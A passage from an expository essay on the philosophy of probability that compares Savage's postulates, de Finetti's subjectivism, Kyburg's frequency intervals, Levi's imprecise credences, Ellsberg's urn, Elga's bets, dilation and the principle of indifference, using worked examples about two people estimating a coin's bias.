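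In *Subjective Probability* (1978), Kyburg objected that the Dutch book argument yields single numbers only if people have to take either side of every bet. To exploit the woman who gave both outcomes 0.60, the bookmaker only needs her to buy. If she gave both 0.40, he needs her to sell at the same price at which she would buy, which shopkeepers never do. Suppose she will buy either ticket for 0.40 or less and sell either for 0.60 or more. A bookmaker who buys both from her pays at least 1.20 and collects 1, and one who sells her both receives at most 0.80 and pays out 1. The bookmaker loses in both cases, so he can't make a Dutch book against her even though she has no single price for rain.

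Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replies that worries about who chooses the side of a bet, or whether anyone meets such a cunning bettor, concern only the "dramatic device" and not the underlying logic. On this reading, a person who pays 1.20 for a pair of tickets guaranteed to return 1 has put two prices on the same thing, whether or not there is a bookmaker to exploit it. This is a good answer to the complaint about cunning bettors but not to Kyburg, because the woman who buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60 has only declined to name an exact price, which is not a contradiction.

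Another gap in the argument is that someone who would pay 0.60 for either ticket alone need not pay 0.60 for the second when she already holds the first, because she can see that the pair will lose her money. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces this objection to Kyburg too, though it concludes that the Dutch book argument is worth more than most critics think. Howson (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, agrees with much of Kyburg's criticism of such arguments. He prefers to defend coherence by treating the rules of probability as a kind of logic, an approach he finds in both Ramsey and de Finetti.

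### Savage's seven postulates

Savage started from choices, because he thought people ultimately want a way to decide what to do. He did not use the bookmaker, and he saw no point in starting, as Keynes had, from partial implication between propositions, which he called "at best a roundabout method of attack".

In Savage's best-known example, a man finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl for an omelet, with a sixth egg, possibly rotten, beside it. The two states of the world are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. The man can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequence of breaking it into the bowl is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. For Savage, an act is only a list of consequences, one for each state.

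Savage laid down seven postulates about one person's preferences among acts. He meant them as standards "to police my own decisions for consistency" and thought they described actual behaviour only crudely.

The first requires the person to be able to rank all acts, with ties allowed, and without circular preferences. If she prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer, she must not prefer the beer to the swim. Savage said that finding such a circle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences.

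The second comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. In general, if a person would not prefer act *f* to act *g* either on learning that an event happened or on learning that it did not, then she does not prefer *f* to *g* now. If she would also definitely prefer *g* in one of these cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then she definitely prefers *g* now.

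This version speaks of what the person would do if she knew something, and Savage wanted a postulate that mentions only preferences. The formal one says that where two acts have the same consequences, it does not matter what those consequences are. Pawitan and Lee think the businessman illustrates a different and simpler idea, that one should choose an act that is better in every case, and they explain the postulate with a horse race instead:

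| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| *g* | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| *f′* | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| *g′* | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, *f* and *g* both pay nothing, and *f′* and *g′* both pay $100, so the possibility that C wins gives no reason to choose one over the other in either pair. If A or B wins, *f′* pays the same as *f*, and *g′* the same as *g*. So anyone who prefers *f* to *g* must prefer *f′* to *g′*.

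The third postulate says that learning which state is true does not change how a person ranks the consequences. Savage considered a man who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. He prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage argued that this only appears to violate the postulate, because the consequences are things like swimming with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while they swim, rather than owning the suit. The man ranks those consequences in the same order wherever the picnic is.

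Savage's fourth postulate is that a person's preference about which event to stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather win a dollar when it rains than when it snows, she must have the same preference when the prize is a penny. The fifth postulate only rules out someone who is indifferent to everything.

The sixth postulate makes exact numerical probabilities possible. If a person prefers one act to another, she must be able to divide the world into possibilities so small that changing what happens in any one of them would not reverse her preference. Savage suggested imagining a coin tossed many times. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that almost no consequence attached to it would reverse her preference. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It requires that if every consequence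 of one act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, the person does not prefer the second act.

### From preferences to probabilities

Savage stated all his postulates without mentioning probability, which he defined with another pair of eggs. A man is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and someone offers him a dollar if the one he picks is good. Whatever happens, he will get two good eggs in exchange for these. If he picks the brown egg, it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. In general, event A is more probable than event B to a person who would rather have a prize if A happens than the same prize if B happens.

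This gives an order, and the sixth postulate makes it possible to assign numbers. Suppose Ruth has another coin, which she believes is fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences, all equally probable to her. She would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 614 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on any 615 of them than on rain. Her probability for rain is then between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.60, and more tosses would narrow this range. Savage's proof does not need a fair coin, because the sixth postulate already guarantees that the possibilities can be divided finely enough for this kind of measurement.

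The postulates also imply numerical values for consequences, which Savage called utilities. Suppose a six-egg omelet has utility 1 and no omelet has utility 0. A five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash has utility 0.70 if the man is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the six-egg omelet and a 30 percent chance of no omelet. If a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash has utility 0.95 and he gives the egg a probability *q* of being good, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility *q*, and using the saucer has expected utility 0.95*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*). The bowl is better when *q* is above about 0.93.

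Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The utility function is also unique, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

"One and only one" means one probability function for each person's preferences. Suppose Ruth and Omar face the same egg and have the utilities above, but Ruth gives it a 0.96 chance of being good and Omar gives it 0.90. Ruth should use the bowl, which has an expected utility of 0.96 against 0.94 for the saucer. Omar should use the saucer, which has an expected utility of 0.925 against 0.90 for the bowl. Both satisfy all seven postulates, so the theorem gives each of them a probability function, and no step in the proof compares the two.

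The postulates do not even determine how a person with inconsistent beliefs should revise them. Savage imagined someone who considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two tosses, which contradicts the second opinion. Most people would give up the second. But Savage admitted that the theory can only be used to detect the conflict, and that there are infinitely many ways to remove it.

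### Why Savage rejected the necessary view

Savage divided views of probability into three classes: necessary views like Keynes's, personalistic views like his own, and what he called objectivistic views. On objectivistic views, probability applies only to events that repeat, such as tosses of a penny, and the only evidence about it comes from observing repetitions.

Savage complained that an objectivist cannot call it improbable that France will become a monarchy within ten years, since the next ten years will happen only once. The necessary view does not have this problem, and he had no objection to it in principle, but he did not think anyone had constructed such a view. Keynes had ended his *Treatise* unsure that he had solved his problem, and Carnap described his own system as only a step towards a solution. Savage took the doubts of two such able enthusiasts as a sign that the task,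 "if possible at all, is not a light one".

This is weak support for his suspicion that reason cannot compel agreement, since many problems defeat able people for a long time before somebody solves them. A better reason is that he doubted anyone can fully describe a person's knowledge as a list of propositions known to be true and others about which the person knows nothing. Keynes's relation needs such a list, because it holds between a conclusion and stated premises. If part of what Omar knows about coins is a feel for them that he could never write down, nobody can say exactly what evidence he has, let alone what belief it logically supports. Keynes could still say that whatever Omar knows supports heads to some degree, but nobody could then check his claim that the same evidence requires the same belief.

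Savage said he would welcome any further criterion that was universally acceptable, but he thought some disagreement would remain that was due neither to dishonesty nor to bad reasoning. He also proved that shared observations will usually bring differing opinions closer together.

### De Finetti's denial that there is anything to get right

De Finetti was much less tentative. He thought it made no sense to look for the one rational probability, because probability is not a feature of the world or of logic that an opinion could match. Neither heads nor tails would show that 0.75 was right and 0.60 wrong.

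One might object that the coin presumably has some fixed tendency to land heads, which Ruth and Omar are both trying to estimate. De Finetti answered this objection with a theorem. Suppose a person thinks the order of heads and tails is irrelevant, so she gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of each. Ruth does this. At the start, she gives head-head-tail a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and she gives the same to head-tail-head and tail-head-head. De Finetti proved that anyone who has such opinions about an unlimited series of tosses will bet exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias and she had a prior over its possible values. The unknown bias is then a convenient way to describe her opinions, and she need not believe that it exists. Savage considered this a satisfactory analysis of a coin with an "unknown probability".

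The theorem applies to Omar as well, with a different prior. De Finetti could ask what would make one of these priors correct. A long record of other coins helps only if the person judges those coins similar to this one, and the coin's symmetry matters only if she judges that the two sides behave alike. Even the opinion that the order of the tosses is irrelevant is her own, since someone who thinks the coin is wearing down will reject it. He argued that nobody can get from the facts to a probability without using judgment. This is true, but Keynes agreed that people need judgment to see what the evidence supports, and he would add that a judgment can be mistaken. De Finetti needed the further claim that there is nothing for the judgment to be mistaken about, and that claim rests mainly on his general distrust of anything nobody can observe.

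Scholars disagree about how permissive Savage was. On the usual reading, he considered all coherent sets of probabilities equally good, so he had no objection to someone who ignored the evidence. Others say he saw coherence as only the requirement that mathematics can check, and also expected people to weigh all their evidence carefully. They can point to his interest in penalties that encourage people to do so. One such penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the next toss is heads, Ruth's penalty is 0.0625 and Omar's is 0.16, and if it is tails, Ruth's is about 0.56 and Omar's is 0.36.

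On the second reading, de Finetti is less indifferent to carelessness, but his view is still not close to Keynes's. A penalty gives Ruth and Omar a reason to think hard and to state what they really believe. Before the toss, each expects to lose least by stating their own number, so the penalty gives neither a reason to adopt the other's.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Keynes could accept Savage's proof but reject its first postulate. He would say that if the barometer is high and the clouds are black, a person may have no ranking between a prize on rain and a prize on 500 of the 1,024 sequences. The first postulate requires her to have one, much as the bookmaker forced people to take either side of a bet, so Kyburg's objection to single numbers applies here too. Savage had considered allowing acts that the person cannot compare, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley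 losing much in power".

The postulates also contain the addition rule. In the horse race, adding a $100 prize on C to both bets must not change the preference between A and B. In terms of probability, if A is more probable than B, then "A or C" must be more probable than "B or C". Critics therefore complain that such proofs presuppose what they are meant to prove. The premises of any valid proof contain its conclusion in some sense, so the complaint matters only if the premises are no easier to accept than the conclusion. The second postulate has some appeal of its own, although many people violate it in choices devised by Daniel Ellsberg, where they know some of the odds but not others. The requirement to rank all acts is harder to defend, because a person who cannot rank two acts may be accurately reporting that she has no preference.

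Savage's probability function is unique only on a less obvious assumption, that each consequence is worth the same to a person in every state. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it does not. Savage's method gives rain a probability of one half. But suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain, when she needs a taxi. Then her indifference fits a probability of one third for rain, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. If every utility doubles when it rains, all her other choices fit that probability too. She still ranks the prizes in the same order in both kinds of weather, so she violates none of the postulates, and we cannot tell from her choices among Savage's acts which description is true.

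Savage was aware of the danger, so he gave the man with the eggs two good ones whatever happens. Otherwise the dollar might be worth more to him on a morning when he also had a bad egg. Savage's general remedy, which he also used for the bathing suit, is to describe each consequence so fully that nothing about the state can change its value. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), a talk to philosophers, he admitted that this leads to an idea of pure experience that "seems philosophically suspect and is certainly impractical". 園 (2001), in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, a Japanese commentary that reprints much of the talk, defends the idea as the ultimate reward or loss a person receives. Savage himself said that the economist Jacques Drèze and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had challenged his convention "seriously, and perhaps justifiably".

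The difficulty matters because Ruth's and Omar's choices were supposed to reveal their beliefs. If Omar pays less than Ruth for a ticket on heads, he may be less confident of heads, or he may care less about money when the coin lands heads. The second explanation is far-fetched for a coin toss, but much less so for bets on a war, an illness or the collapse of a currency.

### A bet on a digit of pi

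Coherence demands too much of people in another way. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so logic alone determines the millionth one. A person who satisfies Savage's postulates must therefore be certain what it is. Suppose the digit is 7, and Ruth, who has not worked it out, gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.10. She will accept 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 7. She is bound to lose 0.90, since the digit cannot be anything else. Philosophers call the requirement to be certain of every logical truth logical omniscience.

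Savage said that complying by computing the digit would be "really wasteful" if it cost more than the prize. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) starts from this passage. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to a paradox. In his book he had already warned of an endless regress, because deciding how long to think about a problem also takes thought.

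Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which appeared alongside Savage's talk, by changing what counts as a possible case. As 園 explains, Hacking called a statement personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. Ruth does not know that the millionth digit isn't 3, so it is possible for her that the digit is 3, and she can coherently give that case a probability of 0.10. Hacking also held that someone may know one statement, know that it implies another, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know the second statement because she has never made the inference.

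People can meet this weaker standard, but it allows a lot of incoherence. By it, someone who gives two contradictory statements probabilities that add up to 1.2 has made no mistake if she hasn't noticed the contradiction. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence* instead keeps the strict standard and measures how far a person falls short of it, by comparing her sure loss with the amounts at stake. Ruth would then be incoherent about pi to some degree, and a little calculation might make her less so.

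The problem is still open. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns that the evidence against the requirement is less direct than it looks. People say they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, and they accuse a cashier of giving the wrong change when they have miscounted. But "credence" is a theoretical term, and such behaviour does not by itself show that their credence in an arithmetical truth is below 1.

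Keynes's ideal believers are logically omniscient too, so this is no reason to prefer Keynes to Savage. But if Hacking is right, two coherent people can have the same evidence and the same priors and still disagree because one of them has thought longer. Ruth may give 7 a probability of 0.10 while Omar, who has run the calculation, gives it 1. Even a committed personalist would not treat their opinions as equally good, and would tell Ruth to ask Omar for the answer.

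## Positions between the two: intervals, sets and known frequencies

Omar can calculate a digit of pi, but neither he nor Ruth can calculate how strongly ten tosses support heads on the eleventh. People do often know how frequently similar things have happened. Kyburg (2013) argued in *Objective Probability* that such knowledge is enough to determine every probability. He agreed with Keynes that two people with the same evidence should have the same probability, but he thought they had to find the right frequency rather than perceive a logical relation.

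### The narrowest class with known frequencies

Kyburg rejected the common view that frequencies suit repeatable events, such as coin tosses, while unique events call for subjective probabilities. He argued that every toss happens only once and that every event belongs to some kind. His example was whether his friend Sam will be at home tonight. Someone who has known Sam for years has a rough idea of how often he goes out on weeknights, and should not use the variety of what they know about him as an excuse for "guessing wildly".

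The difficulty is that tonight belongs to many classes of evenings, and Sam may stay in more often in some than in others. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the reference class problem. Kyburg started from an answer by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which is to use the narrowest class whose frequency we know. Suppose we know the following about Sam (the figures are invented):

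| Class of evenings | Frequency at home, if known exactly | Frequency at home, if known roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All evenings | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Weeknights | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Weeknights with a Western in town | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Weeknights before a chemistry exam | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

Kyburg lists the classes that tonight belongs to and crosses some of them out. He crosses out a class if another class on the list has a different frequency, unless we know that the first class lies inside the second. Suppose tonight is a weeknight with a Western in town, and there is no exam tomorrow. He crosses out "all evenings" because weeknights have a different frequency, and "weeknights" because weeknights with a Western have a different frequency again. Only "weeknights with a Western" is left, so the probability that Sam is at home is 0.40.

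Now suppose there is also an exam tomorrow. The Western row and the exam row give different frequencies, neither class contains the other, and nobody has counted the evenings that belong to both. Every row is therefore ruled out, and the probability that Sam is at home is undefined.

Kyburg's remedy was to allow approximate frequencies, as in the last column. Two intervals then conflict only if neither lies inside the other. The Western and exam rows still conflict, so we still discard both. But we can now use an interval for evenings with both a Western and an exam, even if we know only that Sam stays in on somewhere between none and all of them. That interval, from 0 to 1, contains every other interval, so it conflicts with none of them and we keep it. Every statement now has a probability, though this one doesn't help us predict whether Sam will stay in.

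Kyburg's later rules, which *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out, give a better answer. If two classes conflict and neither is more specific, the probability is the shortest interval that covers the frequencies in both, here 0.30 to 0.95. If one class's interval lies inside the other's, we use the narrower interval, even when it belongs to the broader class. For example, suppose we know that 49 to 51 percent of one-pound coin tosses in general land heads, but only that between 5 and 99 percent of today's tosses did. We should then use 49 to 51 percent for a toss made today.

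Oddly, this preference for narrow intervals can give us a more definite answer when we know less. Suppose we had seen Sam on so few Western nights that we could only put the frequency between 0.30 and 0.97. The exam interval would then lie inside the Western one, so the two would no longer conflict, and tonight's probability would be 0.80 to 0.95.

This system does not use Ruth's and Omar's imaginary tosses. After eight heads in ten, a standard statistical method puts the coin's long-run frequency of heads between 0.44 and 0.97. Intervals produced this way contain the true frequency at least 95 percent of the time. If that is reliable enough for their purposes, both can accept the interval, which contains 0.60 and 0.75. But if they also know that coins in general land heads 49 to 51 percent of the time, they should use that narrower interval and bet as if they had never watched the tosses.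 With nine heads, the coin's own interval would have run from about 0.55 to nearly 1, which conflicts with the interval for coins in general. They should then have used the coin's own interval, because the record of that coin is more specific. This seems too large an effect for one toss to have.

### Levi's commitments

The philosopher Isaac Levi also thought that probabilities need not be single numbers, but he doubted that evidence determines them. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, distinguishes a person's present probabilities from her "confirmational commitment", a rule that assigns her probabilities for any evidence she might come to have. Ruth's commitment is to add two imaginary tosses to whatever she sees, which gives 0.75 for eight heads in ten tosses. Omar's is to add twenty. Evidence produces a probability only when combined with a commitment. In Levi's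 opinion, Keynes, Carnap and Kyburg tended to overlook this because they hoped that logic would determine one commitment for everybody.

Levi thought that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage were right to question the hope that logic could single out one correct commitment. Carnap had gradually given up looking for it and begun describing the many commitments that logic permits, but he still called each of them logical. Levi objected that permitting a commitment is not the same as requiring it. He thought the only commitment logic might require is the one that excludes no coherent probability, which is too weak to be useful. It does not even support the ordinary idea that a hypothesis becomes better confirmed as favourable instances accumulate. This weakness is a stronger reason for doubt than Carnap's lack of success, because anyone who wants a more useful commitment has to add principles that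 people dispute.

Levi also disagreed with the personalists, who held that Ruth could just as reasonably have started with Omar's commitment, but that once she had started with her own she had to keep it for ever. He thought that people can have good reasons to change their commitments. Ruth cannot simply adopt Omar's, however, since that would assume he was right. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi compares her position to that of someone who has to reconsider a belief and first suspends judgment. Ruth can do something similar by treating both commitments, and mixtures of the two, as permissible. After the ten tosses, her probability for heads is then the whole range from 0.60 to 0.75.

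This is a good answer to Ruth's problem. She can't defend 0.75 while admitting that Omar is just as reasonable, so she should stop insisting on it. But Levi offered only what he called "fragments" of an account of when people should narrow such a range again. Until someone completes it, Ruth and Omar can suspend their disagreement but won't know how to resolve it.

### Belief as a set of probability functions

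On Levi's view, Ruth's state of belief is a set of probability functions. The statistician I. J. Good had worked with similar ideas in the 1950s, and the philosopher James Joyce later defended sets as the right response to unspecific evidence. Elga (2010) opposes that conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example of such evidence. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to assign a probability of 54 percent, or any other exact figure, to the next object being toothpaste, and a faster computer would not help. A defender of sets might give a range of 10 to 80 percent.

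A believer learns from evidence by dropping every function in the set that gave the evidence zero probability and conditionalizing the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that the interval alone leaves out part of what the set contains. If Ruth gives heads 0.60 to 0.75, she gives tails 0.25 to 0.40. Suppose one ticket pays $100 on heads and another pays $100 on tails. Every function in her set values the pair at exactly $100, but someone who saw only the two intervals might think the pair could be worth anything from $85 to $115 to her.

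### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published the best-known argument against single numbers in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
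| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they have a single probability for each colour, the first preference means that red is more probable than black. The second means that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow". Subtracting the probability of yellow from each makes black more probable than red, which contradicts the first preference. Someone who gave each colour a probability of one third would be indifferent in both cases. The payoffs are the same as in the horse race, so the choices also violate Savage's second postulate.

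A set of probability functions can account for the choices. Every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black varies from 0 to 2/3. Suppose a cautious person judges each bet by the lowest expected payoff that any function in the set gives it. That payoff is $33 for bet 1 and nothing for bet 2, so she chooses bet 1. It is $33 for bet 3 and $67 for bet 4, so she chooses bet 4. Her choices follow a consistent policy, though this doesn't show that the policy is wise.

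Savage made choices of this kind himself when Ellsberg tested him in February 1958, and Ellsberg counted him among the people who violated the postulates deliberately. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, searched Savage's papers and found that he never disputed this. A few years earlier, the French economist Maurice Allais had shown him that he violated the postulates in a different way when the odds were known, and Savage had called his choice an error and reversed it. Zappia infers that Ellsberg's urn puzzled Savage more, but admits that this is speculative, and Savage's failure to dispute Ellsberg's account is weak evidence for it.

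In a letter of March 1962, Savage told de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. Two months later he wrote to the economist William Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on his own theory as a guide to how people ought to decide. In 1963 he told Fellner that the assumptions of his own theory were unsatisfactory in certain ways, but that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He had already admitted to de Finetti that he could give only a very uncertain probability for total war in the near future. So Savage's main complaint was that nobody had offered him a better system of axioms. The economist David Schmeidler published one in 1989, eighteen years after Savage died, and Zappia thinks it is arguably the kind of replacement Savage had asked for.

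It is harder to say whether the common choices are a mistake. The statistician Howard Raiffa found that people chose consistently once he had shown them another way of looking at the problem. But Fellner found that many intelligent people kept their preferences even after an impartial explanation of both sides.

### Two bets on rain

Elga's argument against sets also begins with bets. He tells a person in advance that he will offer her two bets on rain, one immediately after the other. On the first she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. On the second she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. Anyone with a single probability for rain will take at least one of them, because the first is favourable if the probability is below 0.60 and the second if it is above 0.40.

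If her probability is instead the interval from 0.10 to 0.80, some functions in her set favour the first bet and others do not. On Levi's rule and several others, she may therefore refuse it, and she may refuse the second bet for the same reason. If she refuses both, she gives up a sure gain of $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were 0.45, the midpoint of her interval, but then she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. If her evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is surely too vague to justify an exact price. She could also resolve to take the second bet whenever she refuses the first. Elga replies that once she has refused the first, the second has the same payoffs for her as if it had been offered alone, and nobody thinks she would have to take it if it were.

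Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, and he saw no obligation to judge the two by the same function. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply instead that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and argues that our complicated intuitions about choices over time support imprecise credences.

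A person who follows the cautious policy that fits Ellsberg's urn can also handle Elga's bets if she looks ahead. She can foresee that if she takes the first bet she will take the second, because the two together guarantee $5, while the first alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too, because it alone could have an expected value of −$7.50. She would then end up with nothing, so she does better to take both. The first entry in Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concerns his paper's account of this policy. But the policy still requires exact prices. She will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and will sell one for no less than $80, so Elga can ask why her vague evidence should support those two figures.

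Even if Elga is right, he has not shown that Ruth and Omar must agree. He points out that requiring each person to have a single number is compatible with letting different people have different numbers, and Savage's theory does both.

Joyce faces another difficulty, because he also thinks that whether credences are rational depends on how close they are to the truth. When credences are single numbers, penalties such as the squared difference between credence and truth value give people a reason to report what they really believe. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue that no penalty gives people this reason when credences are imprecise, and that Joyce must therefore give up either imprecise credences or the idea that rationality depends on closeness to the truth.

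### When learning widens the interval

The philosopher Roger White devised a case, adapted here to the bag, in which evidence seems to make a believer less certain for no good reason. Ruth's probability that the next object is toothpaste is the interval from 0.10 to 0.80. The stranger, who knows what the object is, takes a coin that Ruth knows to be fair and paints over both faces. He writes "toothpaste" on one face and "not toothpaste" on the other, with the true label on heads. He tosses the coin, and Ruth sees it land with "toothpaste" facing up.

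Before she looked, her probability for heads was exactly 0.50. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if, and only if, the object is toothpaste. She would see this label in two cases. If a function in her set gave toothpaste a probability of *x*, it gave *x*/2 to the case where the object is toothpaste and the coin landed heads, and (1 − *x*)/2 to the case where it is something else and the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is now *x*/2 divided by the sum of the two, which is *x*. Her probability for heads has therefore spread from 0.50 to the whole range from 0.10 to 0.80, an effect philosophers call dilation. If she had seen the other label, it would have spread to the range from 0.20 to 0.90.

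A defender of sets can reply that Ruth has learned that heads and toothpaste are now either both true or both false, so her doubts about the bag have become doubts about the coin. This explains the spread, but the practical result is still odd. If Ruth follows the cautious policy, a $100 ticket on heads is worth $50 to her before she looks and at most $20 afterwards, whichever label she sees, so she would pay not to look.

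Kyburg's rules give the opposite result. If two statements are known to be true or false together, they must have the same probability, and the exact 0.50 lies inside the interval from 0.10 to 0.80. The rules adopt the narrower one, so heads stays at 0.50 and toothpaste moves to 0.50 as well. Ruth now has a precise opinion about the bag because of a coin toss. Levi, who worked through a similar case with two urns, complained that Kyburg was promising "something for nothing". *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* replies to this kind of complaint that Kyburg's precision comes from added information. Ruth has gained information, but it is hard to see how it is evidence about what is in the bag.

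### Which interval?

Even if 0.75 and 0.60 are both too precise, we still have to decide what interval the ten tosses justify. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too vague to support 54 percent, it is unlikely to support 10 percent as the exact lower limit. Savage told de Finetti that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness that they intended to alleviate".

The statistician Cedric Smith had an answer that Savage and de Finetti took seriously. He took the ends of the interval to be the odds at which a person becomes willing to bet on an event or against it, so they are as definite as her behaviour. But this makes the intervals as personal as Savage's numbers, because they describe the person rather than her evidence, and Omar may have a different one.

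Suppose Ruth wants the evidence to determine her interval, so she starts by admitting every possible stock of imaginary tosses. After eight heads in ten, her probability for heads still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, because her set includes stocks of millions of imaginary heads and others of millions of imaginary tails. A thousand heads in a row would not narrow it. Philosophers call this inertia, and White and Aron Vallinder have raised it as an objection to people who want their sets to reflect only the evidence. Ruth could exclude the most extreme functions to avoid this, but *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that the evidence does not determine where to draw the line.

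Ruth and Omar could each set an interval by limiting the number of imaginary tosses, without deciding how many were heads. If Ruth allows up to two and Omar up to twenty, then after the ten real tosses her interval is 0.67 to 0.83 and his is 0.27 to 0.93. They originally disagreed about the same two numbers, but the new disagreement is milder because his interval contains hers, and after 800 heads in 1,000 tosses both intervals would be close to 0.80. A Keynesian must still say that at most one of their limits on imaginary tosses is right, while a personalist can still say that both are reasonable.

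Kyburg avoids imaginary tosses, but he needs a level of reliability at which people may accept a statistical conclusion. The ten tosses give an interval of 0.44 to 0.97 at 95 percent and 0.49 to 0.96 at 90 percent. The level depends on the context and on how much risk of error people will tolerate, not on the tosses.

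## Whether evidence alone can fix the starting probabilities

Kyburg's method needs known frequencies, and people must still choose how reliable a statistical conclusion has to be before they accept it. Anyone who thinks that the same evidence always fixes the same probability also needs a rule for people who know almost nothing. The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns alternatives equal probability when the evidence gives no reason to favour any of them. Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, follows Ian Hacking in tracing it to a note Gottfried Leibniz wrote in 1678.

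The principle has had some striking successes. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon considered a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart and every position and angle of the needle is equally likely, the needle touches a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32. People who have tried this have found frequencies very close to the prediction. The prediction succeeds because people happen to drop needles in a way that fits the assumption, so van Fraassen warns against concluding that pure thought can predict experiments.

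### A factory that makes cubes

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre, and nobody knows anything else about them. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a centimetre is 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the possible volumes gives 1/8 instead, because a cube with a side of half a centimetre has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic centimetre. Spreading it evenly over the possible face areas gives 1/4.

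These answers contradict each other, because "the side is at most 1/2" and "the volume is at most 1/8" describe the same cubes. Van Fraassen, whose version uses cubes with sides of up to two centimetres, calls the example devastating. We might be able to choose between the answers if we knew how the machines were set, but the principle was supposed to work when we lack such information.

Keynes knew of many similar contradictions. If we know nothing about the size or population of any country, a man seems as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same reasoning, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two judgments together imply that he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France.

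To repair the principle of indifference, Keynes restricted it to alternatives that cannot be split into two others of the same form, both possible and mutually exclusive. "He lives in the British Isles" splits into "He lives in Great Britain" and "He lives in Ireland", so we may not treat it as equally probable with "He lives in France". The principle does apply to the six faces of a die, because "It lands six" does not split into two other results of the throw.

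On this rule, the cubes have no numerical probability. "The side is between 0 and 1/2" splits into "between 0 and 1/4" and "between 1/4 and 1/2", and we can keep splitting forever. Keynes could accept this, since he thought many probabilities have no number. But he also wanted the principle to apply to some problems about continuous quantities. For a point on a line, he allowed us to cut the line into equal intervals and number them. "The point is in the third interval" does not split into statements about two other numbered intervals, so the principle applies.

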